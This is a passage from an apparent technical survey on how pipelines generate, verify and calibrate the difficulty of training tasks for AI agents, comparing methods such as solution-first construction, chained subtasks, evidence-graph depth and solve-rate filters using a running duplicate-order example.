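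This kind of debugging removes crashes, but a solution script that runs can still solve the wrong problem, and the verifier will then check answers against the wrong result. The five attempts help catch this error, because an agent that interprets the task correctly will get a different answer from the stored one. They are less helpful against faulty tools, because Dong and colleagues keep a tool if it passes more than half of its own tests. A faulty tool can therefore remain and distort the stored answer and every attempt in the same way.

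### The duplicate order, built both ways

A task-first generator would begin with the customer's message, such as a request to cancel and refund the later of two orders for the same office chair. A model would then fill a database with her orders and write the final state it expects. If the model gives the later order the status "delivered", the shop's rules forbid the cancellation. The reference solver would probably fail every time, and the pipeline would discard the task without identifying the cause.

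A solution-first generator would begin with a database that already contains the two chair orders. It would pick the later one, check that its status is "pending" and call the cancellation tool on a copy of the database. The copy would then serve as the stored answer, with the refund recorded wherever the shop's software put it. A model would then write the customer's message. For the harder version, the generator would add a newer order for the chair in a different fabric and leave the order number out of the message. It would also have to check that the item details are still enough to identify the two matching orders.

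Backward construction could start from an agent's mistake. If an agent wrongly cancelled a customer's lamp order, a model would rewrite her message so that she wanted it cancelled.

Solution-first and task-first generation differ most on the office furniture task, in which the customer bought everything once in a large order and again in pieces. A solution-first generator can split the large order's items across several small orders and mix these in with her other orders. This gives it a correct answer without solving the puzzle, whereas a task-first pipeline needs a reference solver to find one. But if a different combination of small orders also adds up to the large one, a verifier that accepts only the generator's answer will reject a valid solution, so the generator should search for a second combination before it keeps the task.

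### How checked tasks still go wrong

A task with ambiguous wording can pass a solvability check. If the customer does not say which of two identical chair orders to cancel, a solver that guesses will match the stored answer half the time. *Endless Terminals* requires at least one success in 16 attempts, which this solver would almost certainly achieve. *Agent-World* requires at least two successes in five attempts, which it would achieve 81% of the time.

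Solution-first tasks can be ambiguous too. In the *AutoGym* example, the manager's question mentions only Asia-Pacific vendors, and the restriction to metals comes from the manager's job. Agents in the experiments received only the question and the environment. Unless the environment reveals who is asking, an agent could reasonably count every vendor in the region, and the verifier would mark its answer wrong.

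A task can look hard because its verifier rejects correct answers. Noronha and colleagues measured this on the 350 candidate tasks from their high setting. Before repair, 57% of the tasks (about 200) were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, and 39% of them (about 109) were hard. The pipeline dropped only 70 tasks, so at least 20 of the hard ones must have become easier once their defects were fixed. Tasks built from a blueprint can evidently still contain errors, even though the blueprint includes a solution.

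Verifiers that accept wrong answers are harder to notice, because the more answers a verifier accepts, the more likely it is that some attempt passes and the task counts as solvable. Language models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers when a task is vague. Chae and colleagues describe an agent that never reached the recipe page it was looking for, yet a judge model passed the attempt because the answer contained information that seemed relevant. Simple programs can also accept wrong answers. One of Chae and colleagues' own tasks is to count the cats on a pet-adoption site, and its verifier requires the reply to include "2". If the program accepts that digit anywhere, a reply of 12 would also pass.

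Different kinds of verifier tend to make different mistakes, so disagreement between them can expose a faulty verifier. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected six attempts at each of their computer-use tasks. For all six, the verifier script had to agree with two judges, a language model that reads the record of the attempt and an agent that inspects the environment. This check could catch the ambiguous chair task, since a judge may accept the cancellation of either order while the script accepts only one. Because language models tend to go along with what people tell them, they also told the agent judge the opposite of the script's verdict and had it investigate again. If the judge changed its verdict, the task failed the check.

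Disagreements between the script and the judges led to about one revision per accepted task. The final scripts agreed with the majority of a panel of stronger judges on 95% of 100 randomly chosen attempts.

Wang and colleagues removed the checks one at a time and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the resulting data. Without the agreement check, the model's average over four tests fell from 31.9% to 22.6%, about the same as its 22.3% before fine-tuning. One of the four tests came from their own full pipeline, which favours the model trained on that pipeline's data. On the other three, the model averaged 35.3% with every check, 28.8% without the agreement check and 29.5% before fine-tuning, so data made without the agreement check still gave no benefit. Removing the requirement that at least one attempt succeed lowered the average on these three tests much less, to 33.7%.

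Programs and judge models also complement each other when the output is a document or a report. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a variant of the solution-first approach that collects real files into a workspace, extracts facts that a program can check, and derives the task, a hidden solution plan and the verifiers from those facts. Its developers selected 1,000 training trajectories in three ways and compared the resulting scores on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Selecting by program checks gave 14.9, selecting by a judge model gave 15.6, and selecting by the average of both scores gave 22.1. A program can pass a report whose totals are correct but whose argument makes no sense, and a judge model may pass one whose argument is sound but whose totals are wrong.

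A task is easier than the generator intended if its wording gives away the solution. If a request names the cancellation tool and the order number, the agent only has to copy them. Backward construction produces such tasks when it turns a single step into an instruction, as in the BigQuery example, where one instruction names the button to click. *Agent-World* forbids its task writers to mention tool names or the structure of the database. *AutoGym* goes further and records every value it removes from a question and where the agent can find it in the environment. For the vaguest questions, it also searches the text for any of the removed values.

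Preventing leaks can make a task ambiguous. One *AutoGym* example begins as a question about a nursing cohort's attrition numbers before an accreditation review. At a high level of obfuscation, it becomes "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?" (ACEN is the accrediting body). The agent has to infer that "ready" means attrition below a certain threshold, though another reading could be just as sensible. Part of the added difficulty may come from guessing the intended meaning.

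### The ceiling set by the reference solver

When a pipeline keeps only tasks that a reference solver has solved, it also removes tasks beyond that solver's ability. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this capability ceiling in their pipeline. The ceiling is gradual, as it is in the three-try filter Chen and colleagues used for fine-tuning data. A task that o3 solves 5% of the time has a 56% chance of being kept after the 16 attempts, and one that it solves 1% of the time has a 15% chance. The pipeline cannot tell which of the discarded tasks were impossible and which were only too hard for o3.

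This matters little while the learner is far weaker than the solver. Gandhi and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that initially solved between 4% and 43% of the held-out tasks, so the models could still learn a lot from tasks that o3 can solve. When the learner is near the solver's level, the filter removes many useful tasks and keeps the ones the learner already solves every time.

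Solution-first generation avoids the ceiling in principle, because each task starts from a known solution. The office furniture task could go into a training set even if every available model failed it. Someone still has to show that such a task is hard rather than broken. Noronha and colleagues had human inspectors check that each retained task had a reachable answer and a verifier that matched the task's meaning. Human inspection is affordable for a few hundred tasks but expensive for hundreds of thousands.

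Giving the solver hints is a cheaper way to certify harder tasks. Wang and colleagues gave the solver a hint in three of the six attempts at each task, and counted a hinted success as evidence that the task was solvable. The average success rate was 45.6% with hints and 21.3% without. A model can thus show that a task is solvable even when it can't find a solution unaided. Their solvers were all open models, yet OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of 33 held-out tasks on its first attempt and left 27.3% unsolved after eight. Faulty verifiers may explain a few of those failures, but the result suggests that a pipeline can certify tasks that challenge models stronger than its own solvers.

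## Setting difficulty by construction

A generator can aim for a certain difficulty while writing a task by lengthening the path to the answer, placing plausible wrong answers beside the right one, or describing the target vaguely. These controls take little compute because no model has to attempt the task, but they set only the intended difficulty. Noronha and colleagues' tasks were harder on average when the generation parameters were set to high, yet Claude Opus 4.6 still did well on half of those high-setting tasks.

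### Deeper and wider questions

*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao et al., 2026) builds long questions out of short ones. Each long question starts as an atomic task, which an agent can solve with a single tool call. A model picks a fact from a document, works out how the fact relates to the document, and writes a question about it, such as "What is the total revenue in Apple's 2025 annual report?" The pipeline keeps the question only if an agent answers it correctly within a few tool calls and a model without tools does not.

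Depth-based extension replaces a name in the question with a second question whose answer is that name. For example, "Who directed *Interstellar*?" becomes "Who directed the science fiction film released on November 7, 2014?", so the agent has to identify the film first. Repeating the substitution adds more steps, called hops. Width-based extension joins two questions into one, for example by asking for both Apple's earnings per share and its price-to-earnings ratio.

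The duplicate-order task can be made harder in the same way. In the easiest version, the customer gives the order number. One substitution replaces the number with "the later of my two orders for the office chair", and another replaces "the office chair" with "the chair I first bought together with a brass lamp". A wider version would also ask the agent to change the delivery address of an unrelated order.

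Agents attempt only the atomic tasks. After each extension, language models judge from the text whether the new clue leads to the name it replaces and whether a model can guess the answer from the wording. Not running agents on the extended tasks saves computing and lets the pipeline build questions that its own agent could not solve, but it leaves untested whether questions with more hops are harder.

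When Shi and colleagues had agents attempt finished tasks, accuracy varied widely by type of source. Smolagents, an open-source agent framework, correctly answered 54.4% of the questions about PDFs and 50.7% of those about web pages, but only 22.1% of those about images.

### Chained subtasks

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets a task's difficulty by the number of subtasks it chains together on a simulated desktop computer. A model proposes an easy first subtask, an agent carries it out in at most ten steps, and another model checks the screenshots. If the agent only partly succeeded, a model rewrites the subtask to match what the agent did. The pipeline then repeats the cycle with a follow-up subtask that builds on the current state of the desktop. Finally, a model summarizes the first n subtasks as a single request without the step-by-step detail. The difficulty level is n,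 from 1 to 6.

The method produces tasks that are harder to solve than to make. The agent that produces the solution does one small job at a time, while the agent that later attempts the task sees only the summary and has to plan everything itself.

For the customer with two chair orders, the first subtask could be to cancel the duplicate, the second to send the remaining chair to her new office, and the third to change its fabric to match another chair she owns. The level-3 request would then be something like "Please make sure one chair that matches my old one gets to the new office."

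Success rates fell as the chains grew longer. OpenAI's o4-mini, working from screenshots without planning software, solved 9 of the 50 level-1 tasks (18%) and 2 of the 50 level-6 tasks (4%). GPT-5.1 did better inside Agent S3, a harness that adds planning and self-checking, but its success rate still fell from 62% to 14%. People solved 70% of a sample of 20 level-6 tasks, so most of the hard tasks were feasible.

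Xie and colleagues also tried writing long tasks in a single prompt, keeping only those that their agent could complete.

| | Single prompt: easy | Single prompt: medium | Single prompt: hard | Chained: level 1 | Chained: level 3 | Chained: level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a completed solution | 64% | 33% | 11% | 65% | 57% | 52% |
| Tasks GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 then solved | 60% | 51% | 48% | 62% | 20% | 14% |

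Requiring the agent to complete the whole task removed most of the hard single-prompt tasks, and those that remained were not much harder than the easy ones. A reference solver limits difficulty in this way. Chaining avoids the limit because the agent has to complete only one subtask at a time. The comparison somewhat favors chaining, since the hard single-prompt tasks were meant to take 20 to 30 actions and level-6 tasks average about 45.

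Much of the decline with chain length may come from accumulated slips. If each subtask succeeded independently 62% of the time, an agent would complete two in a row 38% of the time, three 24% and six 6%. The measured rates were 32%, 20% and 14%, respectively. Xie and colleagues found that agents often click in slightly the wrong place and then repeat the failed click. A long chain therefore tests an agent's ability to avoid such slips for 45 actions as well as its ability to plan.

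The scores at the top level are also uncertain because a model judged them. In a test, the judge wrongly accepted 12% of deliberately flawed results, such as a file saved under almost the right name. That error rate matters when only 14% of attempts pass.

A 14% success rate also doesn't show that the tasks suit group-relative training. The agent might solve every task about one time in seven, which would often give groups with both successes and failures. Or it might always solve one task in seven and never solve the rest, which would give no such groups.

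### Misleading material

Another way to control difficulty is to keep the solution the same but make it harder to find. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) does this with CHASE, a framework built for testing models rather than training them.

For questions about documents, GPT-4o first writes a question, such as what a student in New York can do to refuse a rent increase, and its answer. It then writes four similar questions, such as how to raise the rent on a sublet apartment, and their answers. A second model checks that none of this extra information helps answer the original question. GPT-4o then writes long documents that contain the true answer and the misleading ones.

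The code version hides at least four useful functions among 100 irrelevant ones. The maths version extends a word problem one step at a time. For example, if Jack has four pens at the end of one problem, the next problem is to find how many Jill has, given that she has three times as many as Jack. The solver must carry each result forward, for up to eight steps.

In the duplicate-order task, misleading material could include an already delivered order for the same chair, a pending order for a chair with a nearly identical name, and a returns policy for business customers that does not apply to the customer in the task.

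The best evidence that misleading material adds difficulty comes from a test that held the questions fixed. Patel and colleagues took 100 of their document questions and added increasing numbers of irrelevant documents from other questions. All four models they tested got steadily worse. Only the surrounding text changed, so faulty answers or unclear questions cannot explain the drop, unless an added document happened to be relevant to the question.

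The headline scores are weaker evidence because a filter had already removed many easy questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of 15 models from 2024, answered 63.2% of the document questions correctly. Patel and colleagues had run GPT-4o-mini twice on 1,000 questions and discarded half of those it answered correctly both times, which left 671. So GPT-4o-mini had answered about 660 of the 1,000 correctly twice, even with misleading documents included. The construction still made the questions harder than filtering alone did, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81% on questions written from a simple prompt with the same proportion filtered out.

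In the paper's one small training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B generated about 10,000 problems with the maths method, and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on them. Their scores on the CHASE maths test rose only from 30% to 34.7%, from 3.3% to 4.7% and from 12.7% to 15.3%. A weak model both wrote and checked the problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of training on hard problems from a strong generator.

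### Obscured clues

*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) makes questions for web-search agents harder by removing the obvious starting point. Its pipeline picks a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searches the web for its features and for related entities. It then moves at random either to a new entity or back to an earlier one and repeats the search, which produces a tangled graph instead of a single chain. The pipeline samples part of the graph, writes a question about it, and makes the clues vaguer. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", and a founder's name is reduced to the initial F.

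The resulting questions are hard for strong models. With search tools, o4-mini answered 47.3% of them correctly, compared with 90.2% of the training questions from an earlier system, WebDancer. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 38.9% and 84.4%.

However, Li and colleagues attribute part of the low accuracy to questions without a unique answer. They can guarantee that the stored answer satisfies every clue, but not that it is the only one that does. A blurred clue can make the agent search longer or make the question unanswerable, and a low solve rate doesn't show which happened. One of the two examples they print asks for a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital, and its stored answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. If that is an error, an agent that found the right piece would be marked wrong.

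For the duplicate order, the customer could write that she had "ordered a seat for the study twice, around the start of spring". If her account contains one duplicated chair, the agent has to look at more orders than before but can still identify the right one. If the account also contains a duplicated stool, the request fits both pairs, and the verifier will fail an agent that reasonably picks the stool. A generator that controls the whole database can search it for a second match, but a pipeline that draws on the open web cannot rule one out.

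### Ambiguous candidates and scattered evidence

*AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud's post-training team, 2026) builds difficulty into the starting state of the environment. For one group of tasks, a model writes an initial database containing several candidates that fit the request at first sight, so the agent needs a secondary rule to choose between them. The model also spreads the evidence for that choice across several records. The pipeline loads the database into the environment to check that it works, and repairs or discards it if it does not. Once the database works, a model writes a task for it and a program that solves the task.

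In the chair example, the customer might have three pending orders for the same chair in the same fabric and want to keep only the one going to her current address. The orders show the delivery addresses, but her current address is in her profile, and a note on one order shows that she has since redirected it. No single record identifies the orders to cancel, but unlike with a blurred clue, the agent can resolve the ambiguity by combining the records.

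A second group of tasks starts from a sequence of tool calls in which later calls depend on earlier ones. To make a harder variant, the pipeline lengthens the sequence, adds eligibility rules, thresholds and conflicting records to the database, and makes the request less direct. For example, a shop might require a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500, so the agent would have to add up the refunds before cancelling anything. Of the 45,855 tasks in this group, 2,004 are harder variants.

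A third group covers planning and optimization problems. For 2,454 of them, the pipeline runs an optimization program to find the best solution and then writes the task around it. The office furniture version is close to this type, because its difficulty comes from searching through combinations rather than from the number of steps.

Each *AgentOmnia* task has a list of eight yes-or-no factors describing how the pipeline intended it to be difficult, such as an ambiguous goal, conflicting sources or information that appears only gradually. After training, a 30-billion-parameter model's pass rate on a challenging set of tasks from the same project's benchmark rose from 9.16% to 37.11%. This gain reflects the combined effects of the tasks, guided solutions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much any one difficulty control contributed.

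### Asking a model for a hard task

The simplest way to control difficulty is to prompt for a hard task. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, tested whether GPT-4o was consistent about what "hard" means. They gave it 21 programming problems rated hard on LeetCode and had it write 385 new hard problems with large inputs and tight limits, modelled on the originals. They then removed any comments about difficulty and asked GPT-4o to label each new problem easy, medium or hard. It labelled 384 medium and one hard.

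The result doesn't show that the problems were of medium difficulty, because nobody tried to solve them. GPT-4o also rated real problems inaccurately. It labelled 321 of 385 hard problems easy, and its labels matched LeetCode's on only 37.75% of all 1,825 problems. A conventional classifier reached 86%, but it had more information. It also received the problems' numerical limits, which the researchers had removed from the text they gave GPT-4o. In addition, it received the share of submitted solutions that LeetCode had accepted, which is itself a measure of how hard people found the problem.

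GPT-4o's labels may therefore be wrong, its problems may be easier than requested, or both. Either way, a pipeline cannot rely on such a model's difficulty labels. A current model might be more consistent, but the comparison of generators in *GRADS* found that prompting alone gave poor control over difficulty even with the much newer Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why an extra hop may add nothing

A multi-hop question has a shortcut if a solver can skip a hop and still reach the answer. *GRADS* cites studies from 2019 and 2020 which found that solvers can often answer multi-hop questions without following the intended chain.

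The *Interstellar* question, for example, appears to take two steps, first finding the film and then its director. But an agent can paste the whole question into a search engine, and nearly any page about a science fiction film released on that date will also name the director, so one search finds both. A model may also remember the answer. The text check by Shi and colleagues can catch questions that a model answers without tools, but not questions whose clues all lead to a single page.

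Other shortcuts come from the form of the question. If the question asks for a year and the agent finds a page with only one year on it, the agent can answer without using the other clues. A question may also contain a clue so distinctive that the rest are redundant, in which case adding more clues does not make it harder.

Generated databases can contain shortcuts too. Suppose the generator splits the large office furniture order into small ones and gives them all the same timestamp, while the customer's unrelated orders have other dates. An agent that filters by date will find the right set without comparing any items. The task still has forty orders and no two look alike, but the agent no longer needs to search through combinations, which was supposed to make the task hard.

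Misleading material can prevent an agent from succeeding by a shortcut. In the missing-number version, the customer has a newer order for the same chair in a different fabric. Without that order, an agent could cancel the customer's newest chair order and be right.

### Counting only the necessary steps

*GRADS* builds this idea into the generator. It writes research questions about large collections of records and represents each question by an evidence graph. A node is a single claim that the pipeline has taken from a record or inferred from other claims, and one node, the anchor, is the answer. An edge runs from claim u to claim v only if a solver needs u to establish v. The depth of the graph is the number of edges on the longest path that ends at the anchor:

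d(G) = max |p|, over all paths p that end at the anchor.

Agents grow the graph in rounds. One agent searches the records for new evidence, others turn it into claims, and another proposes edges. The pipeline then applies the deletion test to each proposed edge, removing u and checking whether a solver could still work out v. If so, the edge stays in the graph as a link but does not count towards depth. The pipeline keeps the proposed addition that lengthens the longest necessary chain the most, and repeats the search until the chain is long enough.

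Two further rules guard against false depth. Details such as dates and version numbers can be attached to a claim but cannot be part of the main chain. A separate agent merges claims that repeat one another, since two wordings of the same fact would otherwise count as two steps. Ordinary code counts the depth, so the count doesn't rely on a report from the model that writes the question.

The graph is often larger than the question needs, so a selector chooses the part whose depth is closest to the requested depth. This part must include the anchor and every claim the anchor depends on, and only a limited number of branches may meet at the anchor. An easy question has a depth of at most 3, a medium one 4 or 5, and a hard one at least 8. Depths of 6 and 7 are left out to separate medium questions from hard ones. The question is then written from the selected evidence alone, and two more checks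 test whether the sources support each claim and whether each step is necessary.

The same test works on the duplicate order, although *GRADS* writes questions, not database changes. In the missing-number version, the email identifies the customer, her account shows three pending orders for a chair of that name, the item details show that two of them match, and the dates show which of the two came later. These four claims form a chain with three edges, so the depth is 3. Without the order in the other fabric, the account page shows only the two orders that matter, so the claim about matching details fails the deletion test and the depth falls to 2.

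Measured by depth, the missing-number task is easy, but the invented learner solved it in only four of eight attempts. The furniture task would not be much deeper, yet the learner never solved it. Depth measures the number of inferences leading to the answer, not how many combinations a solver may have to try at one of them or how likely the learner is to skip a check.

### Whether requested depth produced difficulty

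*GRADS* compared its generator with three others on software discussions from GitHub, physics notes from CERN and logs of simulated cyberattacks. The others were TaskCraft, WebShaper and a version of GRADS without the graph or the selector, in which the desired difficulty was specified only in a prompt. WebShaper treats a question as a set of things that meet certain conditions and makes it harder by expanding the expression that defines the set.

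Each generator wrote 20 questions per difficulty band for each collection. Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted them with search tools and a limit of 25 turns. The score is the weighted share of expected claims that an answer covered, from 0 to 1, so it gives partial credit, unlike a solve rate. These are the GitHub results.

| Generator | Score: easy | Score: medium | Score: hard | Average depth: easy, medium, hard |
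|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GRADS* | 0.778 | 0.722 | 0.522 | 3.53, 5.50, 11.03 |
| Prompt only | 0.661 | 0.540 | 0.576 | 3.25, 4.35, 5.45 |
| WebShaper | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.654 | 2.80, 2.30, 2.35 |
| *TaskCraft* | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 1.20, 1.80, 2.55 |

Only the *GRADS* scores fell with each increase in difficulty, including on the other two collections. TaskCraft's hard questions needed 2.55 steps on average, though at least eight were requested, and they were almost as easy for Opus as the easy ones. The prompt-only generator produced longer chains when asked, but they were still too short, and its hard questions were no harder than its medium ones.

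Twenty questions per cell is a small sample. If scores within a cell had a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two cell means would have a standard error of about 0.09. The gap of 0.056 between easy and medium on GitHub could easily be chance in that case, though the drop of 0.2 from medium to hard probably would not be. The difficulty levels rank in the same order on all three collections, which makes the overall trend more credible than any single gap.

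The test was also less favourable to TaskCraft than its original setting. Shi and colleagues designed TaskCraft for web pages, PDFs and images, while this test used issue trackers and physics notes. The agents they tested failed more than half of its tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 is a much stronger solver. The flat scores show that asking TaskCraft for more depth had little effect on these records. They do not show that all its tasks are easy.

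Depth only moderately predicts the difficulty of a single question. Across 335 questions, the rank correlation with score was −0.45 for depth, −0.38 for the size of the graph, and −0.17 for its breadth, the number of separate branches that meet at the answer. This suggests that asking for several independent facts adds less difficulty than making each fact depend on the last. Depth predicted difficulty far better than the synthetic labels that Huang and colleagues checked, and about as well as the human ratings in Terminal-Bench 2.0. But it explained only about 20% to 30% of the variation in score, and *GRADS* advises treating the difficulty of any single question as approximate.

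Deeper questions also cost more to make. A hard one used about 434,000 tokens, 2.4 times as many as an easy one.

A more basic limit is that the method's measure of difficulty is partly circular. Language models decide whether each step is necessary, and no human has checked their decisions. A model that overlooks a shortcut will count a step that solvers can skip. The pipeline also writes each question from evidence in the same graph that defines its difficulty, so a hard question is bound to have a high measured depth, which doesn't independently confirm that it is hard. The solver's scores are better evidence, although Opus 4.8 generated the questions, answered them and judged the answers.

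### What training on the questions achieved

*GRADS* also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on example trajectories built from each generator's questions. Each training set had 55 to 65 trajectories, and each run took 24 training steps. The score comes from a test that mixes GRADS questions from the three bands.

| Training data | Physics | GitHub | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | 0.115 | 0.141 |
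| *GRADS* | 0.339 | 0.284 | 0.445 |
| Prompt only | 0.301 | 0.159 | 0.297 |
| WebShaper | 0.285 | 0.184 | 0.257 |
| *TaskCraft* | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.254 |

The GRADS data scored highest on every collection, and the score on the security records more than tripled. However, several features of the experiment favour GRADS. The test questions come from the same generator as the GRADS training data, and each score is the best of three checkpoints on that test. The GRADS trajectories also gave the physics and GitHub models more training text. On physics, they contained 169,000 training tokens per pass, compared with 84,500 for TaskCraft.

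Part of the gain came from the model learning to stop and answer, which has little to do with the depth of the training questions. Before training, it gave a final answer in the required format on only 5 or 6 of 100 questions and often reached the 25-turn limit. After fine-tuning on GRADS data, it gave an answer in that format on at least 95, using between a quarter and two-thirds as many tool calls.

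Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 TaskCraft tasks, and it scored 36.3% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, compared with 20.4% after fine-tuning on the same number of questions from older multi-hop datasets. The gain can't be confidently credited to depth, because the experiment compares generators, not difficulty levels. To learn whether calibrated depth helps, one would train on easy, medium and hard questions from the same generator and compare the results. A generator can produce useful training data even if its difficulty control has little effect.

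Reinforcement learning did not measurably improve scores. *GRADS* continued training the fine-tuned models with GRPO, using 240 new questions per collection and groups of eight attempts. Over 30 steps and 9,600 attempts, the best scores on physics, GitHub and security were about 0.002, 0.023 and 0.021 above the fine-tuned models' best scores, all within the noise margin of 0.043, though the models used up to 19.5% fewer tool calls. Thirty steps is a short run, and each question came up only five times, so a longer run could still show a benefit.

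### Easier for one model, hard for another

*GRADS* also tested its questions on two weaker solvers, and found that all three models did worse as the requested depth rose. On GitHub, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.421 on easy questions, 0.362 on medium and 0.183 on hard. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.194, 0.102 and 0.065. The paper concludes that the order of difficulty comes from the data, not the solver.

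The difficulty levels rank in the same order for both models, but Qwen scored lower on the easy questions than Opus did on the hard ones. A generator set to "easy" would still produce mostly questions that are too hard for a learner like Qwen, and a depth limit of 3 gives no way to predict this. Getting questions that Qwen answers correctly about half the time would require testing it on some and adjusting the requested depth to its results.

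## Measuring difficulty by having models attempt the task

The most direct way to measure how hard a task is for a model is to have the model attempt it several times and count the successes. The count reflects shortcuts, confusing wording and everything else about the task's difficulty that a generator's settings don't capture. But running agents takes a lot of compute, and a success rate based on only a few attempts can be misleading.

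### Counting successes

A developer runs a model n times on a task and keeps the task if the estimated solve rate falls within a chosen range. *ProgAgent* (2026), a method for teaching agents to combine tools, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro eight times on each of four versions of a task that differed in scale. It kept the task only if the pass rate on every version was above 0 and below 0.8 (one to six successes in eight attempts). The filter removed 35 of 250 tasks.

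A developer can also rank tasks by how close their solve rates are to a target, instead of setting a window. To train a model on scientific problems, *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) made eight attempts at each example, changing only the random seed, and kept the 2,000 examples of each kind with solve rates closest to the middle. Ranking fills the quota even if some of the selected examples have solve rates far from the middle.

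### How far off a small count can be

If a task's true solve rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. A filter that requires at least one success in eight attempts therefore discards, on average, 17% of tasks with a solve rate of 0.2 (0.8⁸), and one that requires at least one success in three attempts discards 51% (0.8³), even though such tasks are good for group-relative training.

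A score of zero is also consistent with a wide range of solve rates. A task with a solve rate of 31% scores 0 of 8 one time in twenty, and a task with a solve rate of 63% scores 0 of 3 just as often. A task that the model solves 90% of the time scores six or fewer out of eight 19% of the time, which makes it look harder than it is.

If a task's solve rate p is estimated from n attempts, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many attempts. For a task with a solve rate of 50%, the typical error is 18 percentage points with eight attempts, and getting within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 96 attempts.

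Measuring difficulty this way soon becomes expensive for agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, cite a cost of $350 to $500 for one run through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, or $0.70 to $1 per attempt. At that rate, eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks would cost $560,000 to $800,000. Huang and colleagues spent about $1.08 to write each command-line task, so testing a task repeatedly can easily cost more than writing it. Wang and colleagues report that one run of their computer-use tasks took 80 model calls on average and 4.1 million input tokens.

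If the developer only needs to know that a task is sometimes but not always solved, they can reduce the number of attempts by stopping once there has been at least one success and one failure. With a limit of eight attempts, this takes about three on average for a task with a 50% solve rate and about four and a half for one at 20%. Stopping early gives a rougher estimate of the solve rate, and tasks that the model always or never solves still take all eight attempts.

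### Why filters for hard tasks collect broken ones

Almost every competent attempt at a task with a wrong stored answer is marked as a failure, so the task looks like the hardest in the set. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 50 have wrong stored answers, 200 are sound with a 20% solve rate, and 750 are sound with a 70% solve rate. The tasks with no successful attempts would then be as follows.

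| Attempts per task | Broken tasks | Sound, 20% solve rate | Sound, 70% solve rate | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 102 | 20 | 29% |
| 8 | 50 | 34 | 0 | 60% |
| 32 | 50 | 0 | 0 | nearly 100% |

Only 5% of the tasks are broken, but they make up most of the tasks that score 0 of 8. Extra attempts raise that share, because models solve more of the sound tasks while the broken ones stay at zero.

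A filter for hardness can let through many doubtful problems. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B attempt each problem four times without step-by-step reasoning and kept the 815,300 problems that it failed every time. A stronger model then solved 459,600 of them at least once. The other 44% were too hard for the stronger model, ambiguous or wrong, and the attempts could not show which.

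Checks that take less compute can catch some broken tasks before any model attempts them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such checks on tasks for Beam, an open-weight model. For each command-line task, a script with the reference solution had to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. For software tasks, judge models later examined groups of attempts with no successes to decide whether the task was difficult, underspecified or broken, or whether the grading had failed. The report lists causes of false difficulty, including websites the agent cannot reach and overly strict memory or time limits.

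*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) warns that removing every problem with unreliable generated tests can leave mostly easy ones, because the tests are least reliable when correct and incorrect solutions are hard to tell apart. *Sage-Med* (2026), which trained a medical model, checked the reference answers before measuring solve rates with eight responses per question. It handled questions outside its target range separately and did not assume that a question the model failed was a useful hard one.

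### The windows that developers state

Reflection AI defines difficulty relative to the model being trained. A task is too hard if all or most of the rewards in a group of attempts are zero, and too easy if all or most are full. The definition doesn't specify what fraction counts as "most". The company kept nearly one million of the several million tasks it collected, and found that existing open-source tasks needed heavy filtering once the model was strong.

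Research papers state their rules more exactly, and the rules vary widely. The last three columns below give the chance that each rule keeps a task, calculated from the attempting model's true solve rate on that task.

| Source | Rule for keeping a task | Kept at 20% | Kept at 50% | Kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProgAgent* | 1 to 6 successes in 8, on all four versions | 48% | 85% | 0.1% |
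| *Endless Terminals* | At least 1 success in 16 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| *Agent-World* | At least 2 successes in 5 | 26% | 81% | 100% |
| *Closing the Data Loop*, first stage | No success in 4 | 41% | 6% | 0.01% |

The *ProgAgent* row assumes the same solve rate on all four versions. The rules in *Endless Terminals* and *Agent-World* check that tasks are solvable but don't remove easy ones. The first stage of *Closing the Data Loop* removes easy problems, but it also removes most of the problems that the small model solves half the time. Those problems are the best ones for group-relative training of a learner about as capable as the small model.

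A task's solve rate depends on the model that attempts it. A task that o3 solves once in 16 attempts is probably useless for a 7-billion-parameter learner in group-relative training. Solve rates also go out of date as the learner improves, and *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found past solve records unreliable for choosing tasks.

### The gap between a weak and a strong solver

Attempts by a second, stronger model help separate hard tasks from broken ones. If the learner fails and the stronger model succeeds, the task is evidently solvable. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) builds a task generator around this comparison. Its tasks are questions answered from text, without tools, so they test the method but not its use on agents.

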